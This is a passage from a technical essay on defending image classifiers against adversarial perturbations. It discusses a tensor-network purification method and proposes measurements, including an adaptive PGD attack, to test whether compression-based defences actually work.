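Some defence researchers also doubt that compression alone is enough. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, argue that adversarial perturbations behave more like image features than like noise, so a tensor approximation that fits the attacked image closely reproduces them too. Their method first shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. In 512 ImageNet images, this made the distribution of perturbation values increasingly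 Gaussian, and tensor methods remove Gaussian noise well. The method then rebuilds the image at increasing resolution, keeping each result close to an enlarged version of the coarser one while allowing a bounded difference from the attacked image.

Lin and colleagues report an average robust accuracy 26.45% higher than adversarial training's across several norms. They also argue that the method is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters. That may be true, but an attacker can run the same optimisation on their own computer.

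Three measurements on the same images and classifier would show where the perturbation lies. The first is the difference between the compressed attacked image and the compressed clean image, which is the part of the perturbation that survives compression. Its squared length should be compared with the result for random noise of the same size. Keeping 40 components of a 224 by 224 channel preserves roughly a third of such noise, so a surviving share of 30% would not be a sign of structure.

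The second measurement is how often the surviving and discarded parts each change the label when added separately to the clean image, since length alone doesn't show which part fools the classifier. Each part should be tested both at its own size and scaled up to the full budget. The third measurement repeats the first two with a PGD attack that includes the compression. If this attack succeeds with nearly the same budget and more of its perturbation survives, the defence has removed only the perturbations that PGD happens to find on an unprotected classifier. If the attack needs a much larger budget, the classifier's weak directions lie mostly outside the components that the defence keeps, and low-rank attacks should also be less effective against the defence.
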